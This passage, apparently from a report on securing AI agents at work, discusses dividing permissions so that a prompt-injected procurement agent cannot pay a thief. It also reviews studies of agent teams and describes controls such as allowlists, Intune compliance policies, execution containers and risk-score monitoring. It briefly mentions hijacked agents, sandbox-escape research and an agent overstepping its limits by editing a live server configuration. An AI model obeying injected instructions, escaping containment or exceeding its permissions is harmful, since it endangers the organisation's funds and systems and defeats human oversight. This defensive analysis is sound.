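Responsibility can be unclear among people as well. A team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board in late May. The leaders who handled the security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance, and OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July. The agencies advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for a system of agents and who is responsible for managing its risks.

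A single agent's record would be in one place and in order. With several agents, the organisation has to build that record itself, including which agent or person delegated each task. Even so, a single agent is not always easier to investigate. In the procurement scenario, one agent took every fraudulent action and its logs looked legitimate.

### When division is real

An organisation can check its design by choosing an outcome it fears and looking for the smallest group of agents that could cause it. For the procurement agents, the outcome might be a payment to a thief's account. The check has to cover every route to that outcome, including a shell, a banking session left open in a browser and a helper that inherits its parent's permissions. If any agent can make the payment alone by one of these routes, a reviewer on the official route does not prevent it.

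The payment service also has to enforce the second approval. If the payment agent is only instructed to consult a reviewer, an attacker who takes over the agent can make payments without review. The reviewer needs its own credential, which the payment agent cannot use, and should be able to approve or reject a payment but not change it. Neither agent should be able to widen its own permissions or create a new agent with the other agent's permissions.

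The two agents must not be able to influence each other except through the handoff the organisation designed. Restricting what a handoff may contain does little if both agents can also write to the same folder, memory or software service.

Finally, the reviewer needs a separate basis for its decision. Without reading the vendor's email, it could compare the account number on the payment with one that an employee confirmed before the invoice arrived. Using a different model for the reviewer would give some extra protection, but the separate evidence matters more. An ordinary program could make this comparison instead of a second agent, and a malicious email could not persuade it to ignore a mismatch.

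Few actions justify this much effort. If ten identical agents can only search public product catalogues, an attacker who captures one can do little with it. The organisation can save joint approval for payments, changes to bank details and other actions that are hard to reverse.

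## What does dividing the work cost in performance?

Narrow agents have to pass work to one another, and each knows less about the job than a single agent would. Either problem could make the work worse, as Yan argued from Cognition's experience with coding agents. Researchers have compared teams of agents with single agents in many experiments, but few of these divided the work in a way that limits each agent's authority.

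A procurement department could have three agents with the same tools each read ten of 30 contracts, which would divide the task but not the permissions.

Most experiments divide only the task, or the information needed to do it. They measure how much the need to coordinate reduces performance, an effect that also occurs when an organisation divides permissions. They do not measure how much worse an agent performs when it lacks a tool.

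### Teams whose agents all have the same tools

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work independently and have their answers joined, agents that debate as equals, agents under a central orchestrator, and a hybrid in which the orchestrator's workers can also talk to each other. The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same, so a single agent got more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team.

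The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much the best and worst teams changed it, as a percentage of that rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
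| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or about 28 percentage points. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third examines operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item. The multi-agent teams gave the lookup, the inventory check and the crafting to different agents, and used much of their budget on messages between those agents.

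Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This result held up best in the researchers' statistical checks. It suggests teams of agents will lose some of their advantage as models improve, although the threshold was measured on models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are also rough, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

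Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. This does not mean that the teams got 17 or 4 times as many tasks wrong. The figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination, with a single agent set at 1. For failed tasks, the paper uses a different ratio:

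error ratio = the team's failure rate / the single agent's failure rate.

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time on average and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The larger amplification figures did not significantly predict how well a team would do after the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams. An organisation choosing a design should therefore pay more attention to the failure rates than to the amplification figures.

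### What the extra tokens buy

Comparing teams and single agents on equal budgets is fair, but teams usually have larger budgets in practice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends several subagents to search the web at the same time. In 2025, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

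Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or almost four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the 90.2% gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic considers teams a poor fit for work in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and at the time it counted most coding as such work.

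In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required linking several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% accuracy and the teams between 31% and 38%. Some teams did better than the single agent when both had only 100 tokens, but that was too few for either to reason usefully.

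Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's members write from C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I again measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out a fact from the original material but cannot add one. An agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as any agent that saw only M.

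Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered prompts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single agents when this happens. The inequality also applies only when the team works from the same material as the single agent, so it does not cover Anthropic's subagents, which fetched pages that the single agent never reached.

### Results from late 2026

Results for coding have not changed much with newer models. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build entire programs for 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. One agent either worked alone or could delegate to as many as 20 subagents at once. The score was the share of hidden tests that the finished program passed.

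| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

(The costs for all three models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they compare how many tokens each arrangement used.)

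Subagents raised the score by 1 to 5 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At the same cost, a single agent did as well as a team with subagents, or better. More than half of the gain for GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team scored 87.7%.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but this advantage is shrinking with newer models. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, they added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The advantage was larger with older models partly because their single agents stopped work too early. ProgramBench supplies a working copy of the program to be rebuilt, and teams compared their work with this copy more often than single agents did. When Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction telling GPT-5.6 Sol to examine the copy thoroughly, the single agent gained 6.7 points and cost 50% more,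 whereas subagents had raised the cost by 275%. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer before stopping, and the same instruction did not help it.

All the subagents worked in one container and edited the same folder, so each had as much authority as a single agent doing all the work. An organisation that pays three times as much for such a team does not reduce the damage one agent can do.

Teams can cost less than a single model. In *Delegent* (2026), a leading model passed much of its work to a small, cheap one. Together they answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly, as many as the leading model did alone, at 41% of the cost. On one coding benchmark, spending on the leading model fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. But the cheap model has to be good enough. When Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol subagents that ran on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost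 more.

Teams can also save time. In *RoboTeam* (2026), agents controlled groups of robot arms. With the largest groups, the median task took a single agent 22 hours and a hierarchy of agents 5.5 hours, although the hierarchy used more tokens. Many office jobs have no such time pressure, and using a team for them has no obvious benefit. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compared a single agent with a team, both using GPT-6.1 Sol, on eight power systems. Their plans cost the same for five systems, and the team's cost slightly more for the other three.

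### Differences that disappear on a second run

Agents give different results when they repeat a task, which makes small gains hard to trust. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared two ways for agents to warn one another about failed attempts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks. On the first attempt at each task, there were no failures to report, so the two methods should have scored about the same. Instead, one beat the other by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers ran the comparison again, the same method was 3 points behind.

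For seven of the ten recent multi-agent designs that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy reviewed, the reported gains were too small to distinguish from this noise. Those gains may still be real, since the amount of noise depends on the model and the benchmark, but a single run is weak evidence for a small difference. Lyu and colleagues found that two runs of the same arrangement differed by about 7 points on a typical ProgramBench task, which is more than the average gain from subagents. The PlanCraft losses of 22 to 40 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

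### When each agent has only part of the information

Designs that protect agents from prompt injection often withhold information from them, so experiments that divide information among agents are more relevant to security than experiments in which every agent can read everything.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, divided the data for 30 kinds of problem among teams of 2 to 100 agents. In one of the easier problems, each agent has part of a list of numbers, and the team must find the largest number in the whole list. The researchers compared each team with a single agent that had all the data, and defined the cost of coordination as

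1 − (the team's success rate / the single agent's success rate).

If a single agent solved 80% of the problems and a team solved 60%, for example, the team would have lost 25% of the single agent's performance. With GPT-OSS-120B, even two-agent teams lost 15% to 49%. Teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder problems. The agents often exchanged enough information to solve a problem but failed to combine it correctly.

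A problem counted as solved only if every agent gave the right answer. A company needs only the agent that makes the payment to get the amount right, so it might lose less performance by dividing the work. The three models tested were also weaker than the best available in late 2026.

How much performance drops when work is divided depends a good deal on model quality. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 32 tasks that were easy for a single agent with all the information, then gave half the information to each of two copies of the same model and let them talk. The "tax" is the single agent's score minus the pair's score. They ran each arrangement 50 times per task, and let the single agent revise its answer once to make up for the extra chances that a conversation provides.

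Among 11 models, the weakest lost about half their score when they had to work in pairs. More capable models lost less, but even the strongest lost some. Every model lost the most on spatial tasks such as finding a path, where two agents can describe the same square with different coordinates.

The pairs that failed often invented facts that neither agent had received. In other failed pairs, the agents did not ask each other for missing facts, did not combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without working through it again. Adding an instruction about each of these failures to the prompt recovered a substantial part of the lost performance.

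This remedy is awkward for an organisation that divides its agents for security, because it requires the agents to talk more freely. A secure design may allow only an invoice number and an amount to pass between them. Two procurement agents that questioned each other about every invoice would probably make fewer honest mistakes, but a malicious email would have more ways to reach the agent that pays.

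### Where a job divides cheaply

The loss depends partly on where the organisation divides the job. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents a job as a set of steps, with a link wherever a later step needs the result of an earlier one. A link is a bridge if removing it would separate the job into two unconnected parts. Two agents can divide a job at a bridge with one handoff. If many links connect the two parts, the second agent repeatedly needs information that only the first one has.

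The researchers compared a single agent with three existing team methods and one of their own, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Kind of task | Single agent | Existing team methods | Subagents only at bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 77.1% | 69.1–73.1% | 75.1% |
| Building programs | 54.1% | 45.4–52.3% | 53.3% |
| Research reports | 52.8% | 50.9–54.2% | 55.7% |
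| Everyday assistance | 62.3% | 62.8–67.2% | 74.4% |

A bridge is also a good place for a security boundary, because little information has to cross it. Paying an approved invoice involves a bridge, since the payment agent only needs to be told which invoice to pay and how much, and can look up the rest in trusted records. Finding out why an invoice is unpaid has no obvious bridge, because the agent may learn something from the warehouse that requires it to recheck the contract or the vendor's emails. An organisation could separate payments with little loss of performance and leave the investigation to one agent that can read widely but cannot pay.

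### Experiments that change the permissions

Few experiments keep the task the same and change what the agents may do. The tests of Twin Agent are among the closest to a real division of authority. Hu and colleagues gave the Safe Agent the same prompt structure and available actions as the undefended agent but removed its direct access to untrusted text, so the comparison isolates the effect of that restriction fairly well.

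On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed about as many tasks as the undefended agent, while CaMeL completed half as many. The performance lost by dividing permissions therefore seems to depend heavily on how the agents are allowed to communicate.

Other experiments restrict a single agent, such as the SEAgent tests by Ji and colleagues, in which accuracy fell slightly. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, started with agents that could use every available tool, and worked out which tools each kind of task needed. Their method removes tools in a sandbox, runs the task again and checks whether it still succeeds. For each tool it estimates

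necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it).

A tool that an agent uses often can still score zero if another tool would do the same job. The method then groups similar tasks into roles, and each role gets a small set of tools. A separate program assigns each new task to a role using only the task's description. If it cannot choose between two roles, it grants only the tools they share and asks the user about the others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

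On 325 tasks from three benchmarks, each role had 78.3% fewer tools than an unrestricted agent. The share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after taking over one tool fell from 100% to 15.9%. The restricted agents completed 78.2% of the tasks, which was not significantly lower than with full access (p = 0.21). The experiment may have missed a small drop in performance, and it used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, it suggests that most of an agent's tools contribute little to any one kind of task.

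None of these experiments compares a pair of agents, one able to edit contracts and the other able to pay, with a single agent that can do both. A company could run that comparison in a test system, using old invoices whose correct outcomes it knows. It would need three arrangements: one agent with every permission, several agents that each have every permission, and several agents that each have only their share. If several agents with full permissions do worse than one, the cause is coordination. If they do worse still when each has only its share, some agent lacks access that it needs. Each arrangement would have to be run several times, because a single run could easily be misleading.

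## Can a ban on installing agents be enforced?

Dividing permissions carefully does little good if an employee can install another agent on the same laptop and log it in to everything he uses. Employers usually try to prevent this with a written rule, as Kakao and the Chinese state enterprises did, but a written rule does not stop the agent from running.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers user-installed software in control CM-11 of its security catalogue, SP 800-53. To meet CM-11, an organisation must set a policy on what users may install, enforce it and monitor compliance. Under another control, CM-7, an organisation limits each system to the functions it needs. It can do this with a denylist, which blocks only the programs listed, or an allowlist, which blocks everything else. A newly released agent can run under a denylist until someone adds it to the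 list, but an allowlist blocks it until an administrator approves it.

An employer that bans agents has to find the ones already installed, stop new ones from running, cut off access for people who keep them, and contain any that it approves. The tools for each step cover different sets of agents, and some agents are not covered by any of them.

### Finding the agents

Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, published on 17 November 2026, covers the first step for Windows. Many organisations use Intune to manage their computers and phones. A related product, Agent 365, identifies agents on employees' computers by combining data from Intune and from Microsoft's antivirus and login systems.

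These tools detect only the types of agent that Microsoft has added to them. By October they could detect 60 types, including Claude Code and Codex (Riley, 2026, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*). Microsoft had just added 35 of the 60, so an organisation's count of unapproved agents could have risen sharply that month even if nobody had installed a new one.

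To act on what it finds, an organisation also needs Intune's app inventory, a list of the software on each computer. According to KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents*, the inventory is off by default, so an administrator has to create a collection policy and assign it to devices. The inventory covers only Windows 10 and 11 computers that are enrolled in Intune and joined to the organisation's Microsoft login system, so it may never list a computer with a looser connection to the organisation.

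The inventory lists applications, which do not correspond one-to-one with agents. A code editor can host several agents as extensions, so an administrator who sees the editor on the list still does not know which agents are in it. The same agent may also be available both as a desktop program and inside an editor.

Some Chinese staff had to report whether they had installed agents, but anyone who wants to keep an agent has a reason not to report it. Even an incomplete inventory is therefore a useful check on what employees report.

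### Stopping new agents from running

An allowlist can stop an agent before it does anything. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) uses the older name "whitelist" for a list of the applications and application components that an organisation authorises. Software on each computer checks the list before it lets a program run. The guide is mainly about malware and unlicensed software, but the same check works on an agent.

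App Control for Business is Microsoft's allowlisting tool for Windows. It applies to everyone who uses a device and covers programs, scripts and installers, according to CloudInfra's *Configure App Control for Business In Intune*. An administrator can approve software in several ways, but each causes some difficulty with agents.

| How the administrator approves software | What Windows then allows | Difficulty with agents |
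|---|---|---|
| By hash, a code calculated from a file's contents | That exact file | Every update needs a new approval |
| By publisher | Files signed by a named company | The rule may admit an agent from a company whose other software the organisation uses |
| By managed installer | Software that the organisation's own installation service delivers | Employees have to ask for anything new |
| By reputation | Files that Microsoft's cloud service rates as trustworthy | A popular agent can have a good reputation |

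Hash rules would be tedious to maintain for an agent that changes as often as OpenClaw. Reputation is the wrong test for a ban, because employers usually object to what a legitimate agent can reach on the computer. The managed installer fits a ban best. Microsoft lets an administrator name Intune as the trusted installer, so programs delivered through Intune can run, but an agent that an employee downloads can't unless another rule allows it.

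Coding agents are harder to stop this way. Developers often install them as packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. These packages run inside Node.js, a general-purpose program that many developers need. Once an organisation has approved Node.js, a check on which program is running may not distinguish an agent from any other JavaScript code. Extensions to an approved editor cause the same problem. Sedgewick and colleagues' definition includes components, but an organisation that lists only whole applications will miss them.

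Allowlists therefore work best on computers that do a few predictable jobs. A finance officer probably needs a browser, a spreadsheet and an accounting program, but not Node.js, so allowlists suit an employer mainly worried about its finance department. They are much weaker on developers' machines. A software company can have hundreds of these, and some hold keys to live systems.

### Cutting off devices that have a banned agent

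An employer can also let people install what they like and refuse to let the resulting computer near company data. Intune's software compliance policy, which Microsoft released as a public preview, works this way:

1. An administrator looks up the unwanted application's identifier in the app inventory and adds it to a policy as restricted software.
2. The administrator assigns the policy to a group of devices or users.
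3. When Intune finds the application on one of those devices, it marks the device as non-compliant.
4. A separate rule, called Conditional Access, requires a compliant device for access to company resources, so the login system turns the device away.
5. The employee uninstalls the application and requests a new check. If the device passes, access returns.

KBY Technologies describes a walkthrough in which an administrator restricts ChatGPT's desktop program. The employee gets an email asking him to uninstall it, and the company's device portal shows why he has lost access.

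Burgerhout (2026) notes in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that organisations already use the same chain to keep out computers with old operating systems or unencrypted disks, and that the list of installed agents is just a new input to it.

The preview has large gaps. Administrators cannot select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone programs that run without an installer. Microsoft also warns that an agent with several host applications may need several entries. KBY Technologies concludes that the policy works well for desktop AI applications but poorly for command-line tools.

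These gaps matter more with a denylist like this one than with an allowlist, because a device passes if Intune finds nothing restricted on it. Suppose 100 of a company's laptops have an unapproved agent, 60 as desktop applications and 40 as npm packages or editor extensions. The policy can detect only the 60 desktop applications. Once employees uninstall those, the administrator's report shows no violations, although the other 40 agents are still running on laptops that Intune marks as compliant.

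Cutting off access also leaves the agent installed. Until the employee removes it, the agent can still open files saved on the laptop and use any account that does not depend on the company's login system. Because devices report their software only a few times a day, an agent could also read a good deal of mail between its installation and the next report.

The block applies to the employee's whole device even when the agent is not running, so someone who installed an AI application out of curiosity may lose access to email, files and meetings. KBY Technologies, which earns commission on some of the products it links to, recommends using the inventory to see what staff have installed before blocking anything, then trying the policy on a small group. Administrators can first run Conditional Access in a mode that only records whom it would have blocked.

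Blocking a device does not necessarily block an agent that works for its user from somewhere else. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) gives the example of an employee whose computer has lost access and who asks an AI agent to retrieve information from his inbox. If the agent has its own connection to the mailbox, blocking the computer may not stop it. The organisation has to apply access rules to the agent as well as the device, an option Microsoft began to offer in October.

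### Containing the agents that stay

Many organisations will approve some agents and must then decide what those agents can reach on the machine. Windows can run an agent, or the code it writes, inside enforced limits through a system called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Microsoft introduced MXC in June 2026 and made it generally available in October.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, the post that announced the October release, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the website's files, and it may need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs. Without a limit, it might edit the configuration because that seems the quickest way to finish, and break the live site. Inside a container that allows it only to read the configuration, any attempt to edit it fails.

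An agent's developer chooses what access the agent requests for each task. The organisation limits those requests through a containment policy in Intune, which marks each folder as deny, read-only or read-write and sets whether the agent may use the network. When the agent requests a container, Windows grants the request if it is within those limits. Otherwise, Windows refuses it and returns enough detail for the agent to request less.

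In an example from Microsoft's guide, the organisation allows a project folder and forbids a folder of credentials. The table adds the server configuration from the website example.

| Folder | Ceiling | Access the agent requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Read-write | Read-write | Granted |
| Server configuration | Read-only | Read-only | Granted |
| Server configuration | Read-only | Read-write | Refused |
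| Credentials | Deny | Read-only | Refused |

This answers one of the main objections to agents on work computers, that an agent can normally open everything the user's account can. An attacker who plants an instruction in the project's files could still get the agent to damage the project, and to send the files elsewhere if the ceiling allows outside connections. The attacker could not use the agent to read the credentials folder.

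The ceiling applies only to agents built to use MXC. The Intune policy first covers the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, two of the 60 types of agent that Microsoft can detect. If an agent never requests a container, Windows has nothing to check against the ceiling, so an organisation that relies on containment still needs a way to keep such agents out.

Most organisations cannot yet use the policy. On 20 November, Nair described it as a private preview, which is open only to customers Microsoft has admitted. Burgerhout advises administrators to treat private previews as a sign of where the product is going and to leave them out of rollout plans.

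It is also too early to say how well the containers confine agents. In the code for the early preview, Microsoft warned that some of the generated limits were too permissive and that nobody should treat them as security boundaries. The preview also could not yet block access to specified folders on Windows. Microsoft added that feature and dropped the warning for the October release, but the release has been in general use for only a few weeks.

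The strength of a container also depends on its type. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several:

- Process isolation restricts the files and network addresses that a program can reach while it runs in the user's own environment. It is fast, and it is the type that the Intune policy covers first.
- Session isolation runs the agent under a separate Windows account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. It would help with the finance officer who forgets to close a banking session, because her open windows belong to a different session from the agent's.
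- A cloud PC keeps the agent off the user's machine entirely. If an attacker takes over the agent, the organisation can discard the cloud PC.

Microsoft also plans very small virtual machines, which use the processor's hardware to separate the agent from the rest of the computer. Microsoft mentions research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. An employer with highly sensitive machines might reasonably wait for these virtual machines, or use a cloud PC in the meantime.

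In October Microsoft added controls that tighten as an agent's behaviour becomes more suspicious. Riley explains that each agent has a risk score, which rises when the agent drifts from what its user or organisation intended. The agent may first lose the ability to change anything, then need a person's approval for important actions, and finally be shut down. The monitoring runs outside the container, so a hijacked agent cannot turn it off. However, the score can rise only after the agent has done something odd, and by then it may already have leaked the one file the attacker wanted.

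### Settings that administrators control

Some makers of coding agents let administrators set limits in the agent itself. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code accepts a managed settings file that administrators install on each computer to override users' own settings. Administrators can use it to forbid certain actions, restrict which tool servers the agent may connect to, and disable the mode that skips permission checks. Disabling that mode could make a real difference because many sessions start in it.

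Managed settings have some advantages over the Intune policy. They work on Macs and Linux computers as well as Windows, and they can refer to things that an operating system does not define, such as a particular tool or permission mode. An employer can also use them without subscribing to a device-management service, although it needs some way to deliver the settings file to every computer and keep it there.

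The weakness of a settings file is that the agent's own software applies its rules. A rule on the built-in file tools may not cover the shell, as with OpenCode's Plan mode, but an MXC limit covers both if they run inside the container. An organisation can use the settings file to narrow the agent's tools and an operating-system sandbox to limit what the shell can reach.

A settings file also applies only to the product it was written for. An employee who finds the company's Claude Code too restricted might install OpenCode, which would not read the file. Managed settings can therefore control approved agents, but the employer still needs an allowlist or a compliance policy to enforce a ban on the others.

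Controls on tool servers can apply to more than one agent. A preview feature in Windows keeps a registry of these servers on the computer and routes an agent's requests to them through a checkpoint, where Windows can ask for consent, record the request and apply a policy. By default, Microsoft requires registered servers to meet a minimum security standard. Like AWS's gateway, the checkpoint does not control an agent that connects to a server directly.

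### Agents that arrive without an installation

A ban on installing agents can miss those that arrive in updates to approved software. Browser makers have begun to build agents into browsers, so a browser that an employer approved two years ago may gain an agent in a routine update. The inventory will still list the same browser. If the administrator restricts it by its identifier, employees lose the whole browser. It is better to turn off the agent feature in the browser's administrative settings, if the maker provides a setting for this.

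An operating system can gain agent features in the same way, and an employer can hardly refuse its updates for long, because they also fix security flaws.

Other agents, such as the Deep Research agent in the ShadowLeak attack, never run on the employee's computer. Even a perfect allowlist on every laptop would not have blocked that agent's connection to Gmail or the connection that began the Vercel breach. To prevent such connections, an organisation has to limit which outside services employees can connect to their work accounts.

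An employer often has no right to inspect personal devices, but it can still decide which company systems they may reach. If those systems accept only compliant devices, an unmanaged personal laptop cannot connect, whether or not it has an agent installed. For phones, Microsoft offers app protection policies, which work even if the employer does not manage the phone. An administrator can use them to prevent an employee from copying work data out of an approved application or saving it to personal storage. The policies apply only to applications that support them, and they do not stop the employee from installing an agent on the phone.

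The table shows what the Intune compliance policy can do about each kind of agent and what an employer could use instead.

| Where the agent runs | Can the compliance policy single it out? | Other ways to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop application on a managed Windows computer | Yes | Allowlist |
| npm package or standalone program | No | Allowlist, though npm packages are harder to stop where developers need Node.js |
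| Extension in an approved editor | No, only the whole editor | The editor's own rules on extensions |
| Feature of an approved browser | No, only the whole browser | The browser's administrative settings |
| A supplier's servers | No | Limits on which services can connect to work accounts |
| Personal phone | No | App protection policies, or no access to company data |

The reported Chinese notices went beyond what these tools can enforce. An employer can keep personal phones off its network, but it cannot easily find out whether OpenClaw is installed on them. The reported ban for military families would be even harder to check, because relatives' devices may never connect to the organisation's network.

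### Unapproved use at work

Technical controls matter because there is little reason to expect nearly everyone to obey the rule. The Vercel employee, for example, apparently connected Context.ai without asking the company. Most people who install an unapproved agent probably want to finish their work sooner.

An often-quoted 2024 survey found that people readily use AI their employer did not supply, but it did not measure how many would defy a ban. Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and reported that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own AI tools. Many of the respondents may have worked for employers that had no rule against this, and most of the tools would have been chatbots, which cannot do as much damage as an agent. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells the approved products that a worried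 employer might buy.

News reports on the Chinese notices and on Kakao's rule came out when the restrictions were new, so they cannot show how many agents remained afterwards. A later count would also be hard to interpret. If an employer finds 50 banned agents in March and 20 in June, people may have removed 30, or some may have switched to versions that its inventory does not detect. A rise to 80 may only mean that its detection tools have improved.

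An approved alternative should reduce evasion if it does the job people wanted the banned agent for. A programmer who wants help with code may be content with a contained version of Codex. But someone who installed OpenClaw to deal with his inbox gains nothing from an approved agent that cannot read email, and he may keep OpenClaw on a personal laptop where the employer cannot see it. Even an employer that would rather have no agents therefore has a practical reason to offer a contained one with useful access.

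An employer could test whether providing an approved agent reduces the use of unapproved ones by giving it to half its departments, chosen at random, three months before the rest. It could apply the same ban and detection tools everywhere and compare how many unapproved agents it finds in each half. It would also need to compare how many outside services employees had connected to their work accounts. Otherwise, employees who switched from agents on their laptops to agents on a supplier's servers would appear to be complying with the ban.
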